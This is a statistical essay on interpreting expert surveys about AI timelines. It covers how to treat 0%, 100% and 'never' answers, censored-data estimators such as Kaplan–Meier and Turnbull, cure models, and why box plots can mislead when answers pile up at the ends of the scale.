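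Inattention probably explains few of the 100% answers. The mean probability of FAOL within ten years was 6.0%, so at most 6% of respondents can have answered 100%, as more would have raised the mean. The same block of the survey contained the retail question, where over a quarter answered 100% for 2073. People who type 100 regardless of the question can account for only a small part of that quarter. Careless zeros could be more common, but the 15th percentile for HLMI within 40 years was 10%, so fewer than 15% of those respondents can have typed 0.

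Rounding might be a sign of haste. *Video in Survey Interviews* treats rounded numbers as evidence of less thoughtful answering, and found that people in live video interviews were more likely to round at least once than people who filled in a web questionnaire. ESPAI is a web questionnaire, which may reduce this kind of rounding, but the study asked about ordinary quantities, not probabilities.

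If endpoint answers came from passing inattention, how finely a person rounds should vary from one survey to the next. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven groups by how finely they answered and found that about 80% were in the same or a neighbouring group two years later, a stability they call remarkable. But most people fall into two neighbouring groups, so many would match by chance. Shuffling the answers at random between the 2010 and 2012 waves would leave about 73% in the same or a neighbouring group, compared with the 81% observed. The share in exactly the same group is more informative, at 44% compared with about 32% by chance. People do have rounding habits, but less consistent ones than the 80% suggests.

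### How often "certain" events fail to happen

How often experts are right when they answer 100% is a separate question from what they mean by it. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* discusses a series of experiments that Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in 1977 on people who were virtually certain of their answers to factual questions. The participants were wrong far more often than their stated confidence implied. Many were also willing to bet money on their answers, so they were not just speaking loosely.

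The best-known evidence on experts comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected 82,361 predictions from 284 specialists in politics, economics and related fields. A review of *Superforecasting*, his later book with Dan Gardner, reports that about 27% of the events the specialists called sure things did not happen, while about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance did. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*) that events to which the experts gave 90% happened about 70% of the time.

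Rounding can't account for how often these experts were wrong. An online summary, *Expert Political judgment*, explains that they rated each of three possible outcomes from 0 to 10, with the three ratings adding up to 10. If they kept to whole numbers, a rating of 10 covered every belief from 95% to 100%. Well-calibrated experts would then have been wrong about at most 5% of the outcomes they rated 10, which is much less than 27%.

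Some experts also answer 0% or 100% more readily than others. Tetlock distinguishes "hedgehogs", who explain everything with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many small ones. According to Steve LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs gave these extreme answers more often, and no reasonable scoring bonus for bold predictions that came true made up for the ones that failed. A cluster of 0% or 100% answers in an AI survey may partly reflect how many hedgehogs took it.

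This evidence carries over only to a limited extent, because most of Tetlock's questions concerned the next one to five years of politics, while a forecaster who says 100% for 2073 has allowed half a century for delays. *Long range subjective probability* comes closer to the ESPAI format. It covers judgments made in 1988 and 1997 of the cumulative risk that borders or countries' nuclear status would change, which could not all be checked until 2022. The paper argues that systematic evidence of long-range accuracy should move the debate away from all-or-nothing positions and towards weighing claims case by case.

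Overconfidence isn't universal either. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that weather forecasters, professional oddsmakers and expert bridge players, who all get regular feedback on their judgments, show little or none. AI researchers get plenty of feedback on their experiments but almost none on forecasts for 2073.

In *AI forecasting retrospective*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) found a way to detect overconfidence about AI without waiting for the outcomes. He had asked his readers for 30 forecasts about 2027 and 2030, each as a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer. One forecast was of the percentage of human participants that the best off-the-shelf AI system would beat in a programming contest. Readers could have answered "0 to 100" and been certain to be right, but their ranges were so narrow and so scattered that at most half of them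 can contain the true figure, whatever it turns out to be.

These were blog readers, not a sample of experts, but the result resembles older laboratory findings. *When Less Confidence Leads to Better Results* (Moore, 2013) describes a study in which Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked Harvard students for ranges with a 98% chance of containing figures such as the number of eggs produced daily in the United States. The ranges contained the true figure less than a third of the time.

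Carlini's check also works on ESPAI. The period between a respondent's 10% and 90% dates should contain the true date with 80% probability. In the lognormal model, the group's median date falls inside more respondents' periods than any other date. With the rough values of σ and s from the raw answers, about 78% of the HLMI periods contain that date, close to the expected 80%. For FAOL only about 32% do, so at least two-thirds of those respondents' periods would miss the true date, whenever full automation arrived. The estimate of personal doubt for FAOL is shaky, but it would have to be far too low to account for this gap.

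It would be better to score the answers directly. The ten-year answers from the 2016 survey could be checked from 2026, so the narrow tasks are a natural place to start. Someone would first have to decide which tasks are feasible, which is hard because ESPAI can count a task as feasible even if no lab has tried it. A missing demonstration therefore doesn't prove a 100% answer wrong.

Answers of 100% are also hard to check for the survey's big milestones, because everyone answers about the same event. If machines can replace retail salespeople by 2073, every respondent who said 100% will have been right, including those who should have said 80%. It takes many separate events to show whether outcomes given 100% happen every time.

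### The objection to 0% and 100%

Many statisticians think nobody should give a probability of 0% or 100% to anything except a matter of logic. Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken".

One argument for the rule is that no evidence, however strong, should change the mind of someone who is 100% certain. By Bayes' theorem, new evidence multiplies the odds of a claim by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that by 2060 robots are still hopeless at serving customers, and that this is 100 times more probable if the 2073 deadline will be missed than if it will be met. The odds of meeting the deadline should then be divided by 100. A person who began at 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, should drop to just under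 50%, and one who began at 99.9% should drop to 91%. A person who began at 100% should stay there, because her odds are infinite and remain infinite when divided by 100.

The other argument is about scoring. Under the logarithmic score, a common rule, a forecaster's penalty is −ln(p) if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't, where p is the probability she gave.

| Probability given | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it doesn't | Squared penalty if it doesn't |
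|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | 2.3 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.98 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.998 |
| 100% | 0 | infinite | 1 |

Under the logarithmic scoring rule, raising a forecast from 99% to 100% reduces the penalty by about 0.01 if the event happens and makes it infinite if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% for an event that happens also gets an infinite penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset.

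The infinite penalty comes from the logarithm. A squared penalty, which many forecasting contests use, never exceeds 1. Under that rule, someone who believes 98% and says 100% adds an expected penalty of only 0.0004. But Adamczewski, writing for AI Impacts about fitting curves to the answers, makes a good case for the logarithm. He shows that a small difference in percentage points near the ends of the scale can be a large difference in belief. In his example, a respondent gave 90% for a date 150 years ahead and the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which changes the odds by a factor of 777.

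In the respondents' defense, they are giving an opinion in a few seconds, not placing a bet, and nobody will score their answers. Manski and Molinari suggest that people may round to simplify communication or to convey that their knowledge is only partial, and "100%" is a good enough simplification for someone who believes 98%. People who give extreme answers can also change their minds. LeCompte reports that after wrong forecasts Tetlock's hedgehogs shifted their views by 19% of the amount that Bayes' theorem prescribed, and the foxes by 59%. The hedgehogs moved far too little, but people who were literally certain wouldn't have moved at all.

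The reply successfully defends the person who typed 100, but it is less useful to the analyst, who has to put some number into a calculation. If the calculation uses odds or logarithms, 98% and 100% can give very different results. Recording the answer as "97.5% or more" avoids the infinities that 100% produces, and is probably closer to what most respondents meant. That range still describes only what they believed. Nearly all of Tetlock's "sure things" would have fallen in a similar range, and more than a quarter of them never happened.

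## What happens to answers of "never" or "later than the last year asked"?

If a respondent answers 0% for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, her answers, taken literally, put the whole forecast more than 50 years away. If she answers 100% for all three, they put it less than 10 years away, or possibly in the past. In both cases the date is censored, meaning that the answers limit when it could be but don't specify it.

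Less extreme answers can leave the date open too. The table shows what some possible answers reveal about a respondent's 50% date.

| Answers for 10, 20 and 50 years | Her 50% date |
|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0% | later than 50 years |
| 0%, 2%, 10% | later than 50 years |
| 5%, 30%, 80% | between 20 and 50 years |
| 20%, 60%, 95% | between 10 and 20 years |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | within 10 years, or already past |

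The second row matches the median answers about full automation of labor (FAOL) in 2023. At least half of those given the fixed-years form answered 10% or less for 50 years ahead, so none of their answers was close to 50%. Any 50% date for them comes from extending a fitted curve beyond their last answer.

No curve is needed to tell whether a person's 50% date lies within 50 years. It does if she gives a probability of 50% or more for that horizon. At most half of the FAOL respondents who were asked about fixed horizons did, so the median 50% date in their half of the sample is "later than 50 years", and the raw answers don't narrow it down further. The other half of the sample could enter any number of years, and their median was 70.

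### Medians without a date

Two early surveys offered respondents a short list of periods, the last of them open-ended. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the first in 1973. It covered 67 British and American computer scientists, who estimated in 1972 how long it would take to build a computing system with the intelligence of an adult human. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes their answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

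Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, give the figures as 0% for 5 years, 1% for 10, 17% for 20, 19% for 50 and 25% for more than 50. These add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people rather than percentages. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents, which fits. The median answer is 50 years, even though 40% of respondents answered "more than 50" and so gave no specific date.

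The date is still vague because, as Grace points out, there seem to have been only five options. Someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded up to 50. If everyone rounded up, an answer of "50 years" could mean anything from 20 to 50. Spreading those 19 answers evenly over that range would put the median at about 40 years, or 2012.

The second survey took place at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop there. Participants voted with wireless devices, and Müller and Bostrom later obtained the results from the organisers. This time the survey included a separate option for "never". The table groups the answers to three of the questions.

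| Earliest time at which... | Within 50 years | Later | Never | Median of all answers | Median without "never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| machines can simulate every aspect of human intelligence | 23 | 50 | 50 | later than 50 years | later than 50 years |
| we understand the brain's basic operations well enough to simulate thought | 44 | 26 | 19 | later than 50 years | 26 to 50 years |
| we understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate thought | 51 | 44 | 15 | later than 50 years | 26 to 50 years |

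For the first question, the median is later than 2056 with or without the "never" votes. The 25th percentile of all answers is also later than 2056, because only 19% of voters chose a period within 50 years. For the two questions about the brain, dropping the "never" votes moves the median from beyond the 50-year limit to within it.

A summary can easily turn a lower limit into a date. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) correctly lists the AI@50 median in its table as more than 50 years, which means later than 2056. But its opening summary gives medians in the 2050s for two of the three surveys that asked for predictions without probabilities, and 2085 for the third. AI@50 has to be one of the first two, so the summary wrongly places its median in the 2050s.

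### "Never" as a limit on probability

Müller and Bostrom's own survey, from 2012 and 2013, used the fixed-probabilities form. Respondents picked the years in which high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), by the survey's less demanding definition, would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. For each probability they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The survey received 170 responses from the 549 people invited, who were participants in two sets of conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors.

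| Probability of HLMI | Median year | Mean year | Chose "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2022 | 2036 | 2 (1.2%) |
| 50% | 2040 | 2081 | 7 (4.1%) |
| 90% | 2075 | 2183 | 28 (16.5%) |

Müller and Bostrom say they excluded "never" answers from their averages. This presumably applies to both medians and means, since their tables list the two side by side. One more answer of 5000 would have raised the mean for 90% by about 20 years, but one more "never" would have left it unchanged, even though "never" is the more sceptical answer.

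The effect on a median is easy to work out. Suppose a share n of the respondents say "never" and the analyst reports the median of the others. If "never" counts as later than every date, the median of the whole group lies further along the dated answers, at the percentile

0.5 / (1 − n)

For the 90% question, n is 0.165, so the true median is the 60th percentile of the dated answers, not the 50th. The published tables don't include that percentile, but if the dated answers had about the same spread, in ratios, as ESPAI's answers to the same question about HLMI, it would be around 2090 instead of 2075. For the 50% question, the true median is the 52nd percentile of the dated answers, so the median of 2040 would barely change.

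Someone who ticks "never" for 90% need not believe that HLMI is impossible. She may think there is a 70% chance that it arrives eventually, in which case her cumulative curve levels off at 70% and never gets to 90%. Since "never" at a lower probability implies "never" at the higher ones, the counts show roughly how likely the respondents thought HLMI was to arrive at all:

| Chance that HLMI ever arrives | Respondents |
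|---|---|
| below 10% | 2 |
| 10% to 50% | 5 |
| 50% to 90% | 21 |
| 90% or more | 142 |

This assumes that everyone answered all three parts consistently. The average chance of HLMI ever arriving is between 82% and 96%, depending on whether we use the lowest or highest value in each range. The question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, so the doubts in this table should be about the technology, not wars or collapse.

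The wording of the "never" option affects whether this reading works. In 2011, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom asked 35 conference participants for the same three dates. According to AI Impacts, they invited people to answer "never" if they believed the milestone would never be reached. Someone who gave the milestone a 70% chance of ever being reached would not believe that, but she would have no date for 90% either. She would have had to answer "never" despite the instruction or make up a year.

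People also don't express this belief consistently. When asked at the start of the 2012–13 questionnaire which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, 17.8% of respondents, or about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven people said HLMI would never have a 50% chance of existing, so at least 23 of the 30 must have given a date for 50% or left that question blank.

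### Dropping the late answers

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI & Machine Learning Disruption Timeline Survey Results* shows how much the treatment of these answers can matter. In 2017, 140 people estimated when various milestones would arrive, and the survey combined "later" and "never" into one answer. When asked about AI raising the median income of US workers by 15%, 71 of the 140 chose that answer. This made "later or never" the median answer, but the published median is 2030.

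The only plausible explanation is that the analysis left those 71 people out and took the median of the other 69. If it did the same throughout, the other medians are too early as well. For the question of when computers would use most of the energy consumed in the US, 100 people gave a date and 40 answered "later or never". The true median of all 140 answers lies between the 70th and 71st earliest, which is the 70th percentile of the dated answers.

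The slides give a standard deviation for each question but not the individual answers. The last column below shows an estimate of the median of all 140 answers, calculated from that standard deviation by assuming that the dated answers follow a bell curve around the published median.

| Milestone | "Later or never" | Published median | Median of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot beats a ranked tennis player | 17 | 2028 | about 2029 |
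| AI takes over half of managers' task assignment and evaluation at most Fortune 500 companies | 30 | 2031 | about 2033 |
| Treaty on AI in cyberwarfare | 37 | 2029 | about 2032 |
| Computers use most US energy | 40 | 2030 | about 2034 |
| AI raises median US income by 15% | 71 | 2030 | later or never |

If some of the 140 people skipped a question, the share of late answers was higher than this, and the true median is even later.

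Dropping the late answers also changes the order of the milestones. By the published medians, the rise in incomes comes a year before AI takes over half of those management functions, but it comes last when every respondent is counted. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy instead labels robotic surgery the milestone "believed to happen last/never", apparently because the dated answers for that milestone had the latest average. The Initiative's summary lists income effects among the areas of disagreement and doubt, so the team clearly noticed the 71 answers, even though the median doesn't reflect them.

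The slides also give a "95% CI" for each question, which is the mean plus or minus about two standard deviations. It describes the spread of the dated answers, not the precision of the average. For the tennis match, it runs from 2014, three years before the survey, to 2046. A symmetrical range fits these answers poorly because they can't lie in the past and the latest ones were left out before the spread was calculated.

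### A date that applies only if the event happens

A survey can avoid a "never" option by asking how likely the event is before some distant year, and when it would happen if it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports results in this form from its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments).

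The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The definition requires a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labor. Assuming the panel does agree before 2100, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

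The median year of 2050 is conditional on the panel agreeing by 2100. If one forecaster held all of the experts' median views, her overall chance of AGI by a given year would be the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8.

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| end of 2099 | 100% | 80% |

So she thinks AGI by 2050 is less likely than not. Her unconditional chance reaches 50% when her conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between her conditional chances for 2050 and 2065, so linear interpolation puts her unconditional median at about 2057. The formula is the same as for "never" answers, except that n is now one person's 20% chance of no AGI before 2100 instead of a share of respondents. If she had put the chance of AGI before 2100 below 50%, she would have no unconditional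 median before 2100.

The institute's heading for these results gives a median forecast of AGI by 2050 but omits the condition. A reader could easily take that to mean a 50% chance of AGI by 2050. The full text gives both numbers, but people are more likely to repeat the date than the condition.

The calculation is exact for one forecaster but not for a panel, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Here is an invented panel of three:

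| Forecaster | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it happens | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| C | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Median | 80% | 50% | 28.5% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 40%, but the median of the three overall chances is 28.5%. If A and B swapped their conditional answers, the medians of the first two columns would stay the same, but the overall chances would be 76%, 24% and 20%, and their median would fall to 24%.

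The medians do combine correctly when the forecasters rank in the same order on both questions, because the same person then gives the median answer to each. This may be roughly true of the real panel, since someone who thinks AGI is likely this century might also expect it sooner. The institute could check by multiplying each person's two answers before taking the median.

When a survey asks for the year AGI will arrive, assuming it does, a forecaster who gives it a 5% chance before 2100 still has to name a year, and her year counts as much as anyone else's in the median. She might well say 2050, reasoning that if she is wrong about AI, she is probably wrong about its speed as well. Her scepticism would then appear only in the probability she gave.

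### Working with incomplete dates

When everyone chooses from the same options, the simplest remedy is to rank "never" as later than every date and report medians and other percentiles. ESPAI replaces "never" with 100 million years, which has the same effect on a median. If half or more of the answers are "never", the median should be reported as "never". Ranking the answers this way requires no guess about the missing dates, but it assumes that people who tick "never" mean it. Some may tick it because they don't know or because they object to the question.

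Ranking stops working when the options end at different years. Suppose ten people give their 50% dates. Five choose from a list that ends at 20 years. One answers 8, one answers 15 and three answer "later than 20". The other five have a list that ends at 50 years and answer 10, 18, 30, 40 and "later than 50". If we put all the "later" answers last, the middle two answers are 30 and 40 and the median is 35. But "later than 20" could mean 25, so it shouldn't automatically rank behind 40. Dropping the "later" answers is worse, as it gives a median of 16.5.

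Medical statisticians have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive. Their standard solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It goes through the dates in order and, at each one, uses only the people whose answers could still fall on that date.

In the example, all ten people could have named any date up to 20 years, and four did, so each of those dates gets 10% of the total and 60% is left. Only three answers give any information about dates beyond 20 years: 30, 40 and "later than 50". The estimator divides the remaining 60% equally among those three answers.

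| Years ahead | Share of 50% dates reached |
|---|---|
| 8 | 10% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 15 | 30% |
| 18 | 40% |
| 30 | 60% |
| 40 | 80% |
| later than 50 | the remaining 20% |

The curve first passes 50% at 30 years, so the estimated median is 30 years. This amounts to assuming that the answers of the three people who could say only "later than 20" would have been distributed like those of the three others beyond 20 years.

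That assumption is reasonable if respondents are assigned to lists at random. It fails if the lists go to groups with different opinions, or if the list itself influences the answer. The method also can't recover dates later than the last year on any list. In a single ESPAI wave, everyone who answers the FAOL question in the fixed-years form has the same 50-year limit, so the Kaplan–Meier curve for their 50% dates would end at 50 years, with at least half of those dates later than that.

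The fixed-years form is harder to handle because it gives intervals, such as "between 20 and 50 years", instead of exact dates. Bruce Turnbull's 1976 estimator handles any mixture of overlapping intervals. Suppose three people say "within 20 years", one says "20 to 50 years" and two say "later than 50 years". Another four can say only "within 50 years", and two can say only "later than 20 years".

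The calculation first treats the three periods as equally likely. The four vague answers of "within 50 years" then count as two for the first period and two for the second, and the two answers of "later than 20 years" count as one each for the second and third. This gives totals of 5, 4 and 3. Each later round divides the vague answers again in proportion to the latest totals. After a few rounds the totals settle at about 5.3, 3.8 and 2.9, so the estimated shares are 44%, 32% and 24%.

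In his analysis of ESPAI for AI Impacts, Adamczewski notes that the raw fixed-years answers about HLMI and FAOL can't be combined directly, because the last horizon was 40 years for one and 50 for the other. Turnbull's method could help by combining the respondents' 50% dates without fitting a curve to each person's answers.

But it would treat the two groups as if they had answered the same question, which their answers make doubtful. At least half of the HLMI respondents had a 50% date within 40 years. The share of FAOL respondents with one within 50 years was almost certainly lower, since their median answer at 50 years was only 10%. In any one group, the share within 50 years must be at least as large as the share within 40. Turnbull's method would still return a curve, but the curve wouldn't show that the groups disagreed.

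### Allowing for a milestone that never arrives

Kaplan–Meier and Turnbull both group together everything beyond the last limit, which may include distant dates, "never", or both. Cure models are meant to separate distant dates from "never". The name comes from medicine, where some patients are cured and never relapse, however long doctors follow them.

For one respondent's forecast, a cure model multiplies an ordinary cumulative curve by the chance that the milestone ever arrives, written here as π. With the lognormal curve used earlier, her probability that it arrives within t years is

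p = π × Φ( ln(t/m) / σ )

where m is now her median date if the milestone does arrive, and σ is her uncertainty about that date. The curve levels off at π instead of 100%. If π is below 90%, she has no 90% date, and "never" is the correct answer to that part of a fixed-probabilities question.

The difficulty is estimating π from answers that end too soon. Take a respondent who gives the median FAOL answers of 0%, 2% and 10% for 10, 20 and 50 years. Two very different beliefs fit them equally well:

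| Years ahead | Certain to arrive, but late (π = 100%, m = 229 years, σ = 1.19) | Will probably never arrive (π = 20%, m = 50 years, σ = 0.715) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 2% | 2% |
| 50 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 24% | 17% |
| 200 | 45% | 19% |
| 500 | 74% | 20% |

With the first set of beliefs, she is sure that full automation will come and expects it to take more than two centuries. With the second, she thinks there is an 80% chance that it never happens, but that it will take about 50 years if it does. She would give the same three answers, after rounding, with either set.

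A cure model fitted to those answers would still produce a value of π, but the value would depend on the assumed shape of the curve, not on anything she said. A survey could distinguish the two beliefs with one more answer, either a probability for 200 years ahead or a direct estimate of the chance that full automation ever happens.

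## What does a box plot hide when many answers sit at 0% or 100%?

A box plot reduces hundreds of answers to about five numbers. That works well when most answers cluster in the middle, with fewer towards each side, but badly when a quarter or more of respondents give the same answer at one end of the scale.

### How to draw a box plot

The statistician John Tukey introduced the box plot in 1970. Hadley Wickham and Lisa Stryjewski, quoted in FlowingData's *40 years of boxplots* (2011), note that he designed it for people to calculate and draw by hand, which explains why it uses so few numbers.

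Suppose nine experts say that a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving within 5, 8, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 years. The steps are as follows:

1. Draw a line at the median, 20.
2. Draw a box around it from the 25th percentile, 10, to the 75th percentile, 40. The box is as long as the interquartile range, here 30 years.
3. Multiply the interquartile range by 1.5, which gives 45, and measure that distance outwards from both ends of the box. This gives limits of −35 and 85 years.
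4. Draw a line, or whisker, from each end of the box to the farthest answer within the limits. The whiskers end at 5 and 60.
5. Mark every answer beyond the limits with a dot. The only one here is 100, which the plot treats as an outlier.

The factor of 1.5 suits data that follow a bell curve, where only about 0.7% of the data fall outside the limits (Hofmann, Kafadar and Wickham, 2011, *Letter-value plots*). The rule flags an answer only for being far from the others, so an outlier in this sense need not be a mistake.

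In the box plots that Adamczewski drew for AI Impacts, the whiskers end at the 15th and 85th percentiles. Each whisker covers a tenth of the answers, and up to 15% of the answers lie beyond each end. On a bell curve, these whiskers reach about one standard deviation from the centre, while Tukey's whiskers reach 2.7.

The difference affects how to read the plot for retail salespeople in 2043, where the box runs from 30% to 90% and the whiskers from 10% to 98%. As many as 30% of respondents could have answered outside these whiskers, but a reader who assumed Tukey's convention would conclude that nobody had said 0% or 100%. Tukey's limits for the same answers would be −60% and 180%, so his whiskers would run to the lowest and highest answers, probably 0% and 100%, and would look the same whether one person or fifty had given those answers.

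Percentile whiskers also don't depend on how extreme the most distant answers are. Answers of "never" and 500 years both count as late, so the whisker for dates ends in a sensible place without special treatment. Both conventions are in use, so the caption has to specify which one applies.

### When the box reaches the limit

In the plot for retail salespeople in 2073, the median line is at 90% and the top of the box is at 100%, because more than a quarter of respondents answered 100%. The 85th percentile is also 100%, so the upper whisker has no length. Tukey's upper whisker would disappear too, since it has to end at an actual answer and no answer can exceed 100%.

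The upper half of this plot would look the same whether 26% or 49% of respondents said 100%. About 390 people probably answered in this form, so those shares correspond to roughly 100 and 190 people. If more than half said 100%, the median line would also be at 100%.

| Share who said 100% | Whiskers at the 15th and 85th percentiles | Tukey's whiskers |
|---|---|---|
| under 15% | upper whisker ends below 100% | upper whisker usually ends at 100%, even for a single such answer |
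| 15% to 25% | upper whisker ends at 100%, box ends below it | as above |
| 25% to 50% | box ends at 100%, no upper whisker | the same |
| 50% to 75% | median line also at 100% | the same |
| 75% to 85% | box shrinks to a line at 100%, lower whisker remains | box shrinks to a line, and every other answer is an outlier |
| over 85% | only the line at 100% is left | as above |

Percentile whiskers work somewhat better when a small share of answers sits at 0% or 100%, because they show the difference between a 10% share and a 20% share. Neither kind of whisker helps when the share is between 25% and 50%, as it is for the retail answers.

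The same thing happens at 0%. For full automation of labor (FAOL) within ten years, the median answer was 0% and the 85th percentile was 10%, so the share of zeros could be anything from about half to just under 85%. If that share was below 75%, the box runs from 0% to some higher value, but if it was 75% or more, the interquartile range is zero and the box is a flat line. Tukey's limits would then both be 0%, and an answer of 1% would count as an outlier under his rule.

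### Two panels with the same box plot

A box plot can also look the same for very different patterns of opinion. Suppose two panels of 20 experts each give the probability that a milestone arrives by a certain year:

- Panel A answers 5, 5, 15, 15, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 55, 65, 70, 80 and 90%, and six people say 100%.
- Panel B answers 5, 5, 15 and 15%, six people say 20%, and ten say 100%.

For both panels, the box runs from 20% to 100%, with a median line at 60% and no upper whisker. The lower whisker ends at 5% under Tukey's convention and at 15% under Adamczewski's. Marking the mean, as some box plots do, wouldn't distinguish the panels because it is 58% for both.

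The two plots summarize very different opinions. Panel A's answers cover most of the scale. In Panel B, ten people think the milestone is unlikely and ten call it certain. Panel B's median of 60% is the midpoint between its two middle answers, 20% and 100%, so every answer is at least 40 points away from it.

Potter points out in *Methods for Presenting Statistical Information* that box plots hide the number of peaks in the data, so distinct distributions can look alike. Hubert and Vandervieren (2008), in *An adjusted boxplot for skewed distributions*, describe the box plot as a tool for continuous data with a single peak. Answers that pile up at 100% aren't continuous, and the fitted probabilities for FAOL in 2080 and 2100 have more than one peak because they cluster near 0% and 100%.

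If a box is longer than 50 points on a scale from 0% to 100%, answers are on average denser outside the box than inside it, because the middle half of the answers takes up more than half of the scale and the other half must fit into the rest. The boxes in both panels are 80 points long. The box for retail salespeople in 2043 is 60 points long, so half of those answers lie in the remaining 40 points. But the length of a box doesn't show whether the middle is thinly populated, as in panel A, or empty, as in panel B.

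### Ordinary answers marked as outliers

Tukey's rule marked one of the nine experts in the first example, who said 100 years, as an outlier. Yet each answer in that list, including hers, is between 1.25 and 1.67 times the one before it. Her answer counts as an outlier because the rule allows the same 45 years below the lower quartile as above the upper one, which is more than enough for early dates but too little for late ones.

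A logarithmic scale removes the dot at 100 years. The box from 10 to 40 years covers a factor of 4, and one and a half times that distance on the logarithmic scale is a factor of 4^1.5, or 8. The limits are now 10/8 = 1.25 years and 40 × 8 = 320 years, and no answer lies outside them. The analyst has to calculate the limits from the logarithms of the answers, because the dot stays if the limits are calculated in ordinary years and only the axis is redrawn.

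The table below applies both versions of the rule to the survey's 50% dates. The published percentiles don't include the quartiles, so the table uses the lognormal model with the spreads estimated earlier, 0.95 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 1.11 for FAOL.

| | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Box in the model | 10.5 to 38 years | 33 to 148 years |
| Latest date inside the limits, ordinary scale | 79 years | 320 years |
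| Share of answers marked as too late | 7% | 9% |
| Share marked as too early | none | none |
| Limits on a logarithmic scale | 1.5 to 260 years | 3.5 to 1,400 years |
| Share marked at both ends together | 0.7% | 0.7% |

On the ordinary scale, a box plot would show about 65 of the 875 dates given for HLMI as outlier dots, all from people who expect it late. A reader could easily take these for crank responses or typing errors, though the model contains neither.

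"Never" answers are a problem even on a logarithmic axis. ESPAI replaces "never" with 100 million years, so an axis that starts at one year has to cover eight factors of ten, and the FAOL box would take up only 8% of its length. It is better to end the axis at a few thousand years and show the number of "never" answers separately.

Probabilities near the ceiling have the opposite problem: the rule can mark doubters but never people who are certain. When the top of the box is at 100% and the bottom is at Q, the lower limit is

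Q − 1.5 × (100 − Q) = 2.5Q − 150

This limit is above zero whenever Q is above 60%. In the version of the lognormal model that matches the median retail answers, the 25th percentile for 50 years ahead is 73%, which puts the limit at 32.5%. A respondent who gave a 30% chance that machines could take over retail sales by 2073 would be an outlier, but one who gave 100% would not, even though 100% is a much stronger claim.

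### Which parts of the picture are reliable

The ends of the box are correct percentiles of the answers. When the box for 2073 reaches 100% and its median line is at 90%, at least a quarter of respondents answered 100% and at least half answered 90% or more. Even if every answer of 100% stood for something between 97.5% and 100%, the median would still be 90% and the top of the box would move down by at most 2.5 points.

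The width of the box is a less reliable guide to how much respondents agree. In the lognormal model with equal doubt and disagreement, the box shrinks from 50 points for 20 years ahead to about 25 points for 50 years ahead, although the respondents' views are the same. A reader comparing the real boxes for 2043 and 2073 might wrongly conclude that experts agree more about the distant future than the near future. The lopsided shape of the 2073 plot is no more reliable, because the median is only 10 points below the 100% ceiling.

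In Nightingale's *I've Stopped Using Box Plots. Should You?*, a trainer who has explained these plots to thousands of workshop participants reports that most people don't know how to read them. Each half of the box holds about a quarter of the answers, so the shorter half is more crowded, even though a longer section of the plot looks as if it holds more answers. For 2073, the crowding is greatest at the top edge, where more than a quarter of the answers take up no space.

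### Histograms

A histogram counts how many answers fall into each of several ranges. For survey answers like these, 0% and 100% need bars of their own. With that change, the two panels look nothing alike:

| Answer | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| exactly 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 1–20% | 6 | 10 |
| 21–40% | 2 | 0 |
| 41–60% | 2 | 0 |
| 61–80% | 3 | 0 |
| 81–99% | 1 | 0 |
| exactly 100% | 6 | 10 |

If the last bar covered everything from 81% to 100%, it would contain seven people in panel A, and readers couldn't tell that six of them had answered 100%. The histograms in Adamczewski's analysis for AI Impacts have a similar limitation because they show probabilities from fitted curves. A curve that reaches 99.9% by a given year appears in almost the same place as an answer of 100%, so the histograms show clusters near 0% and 100% but not how many people gave exactly those answers.

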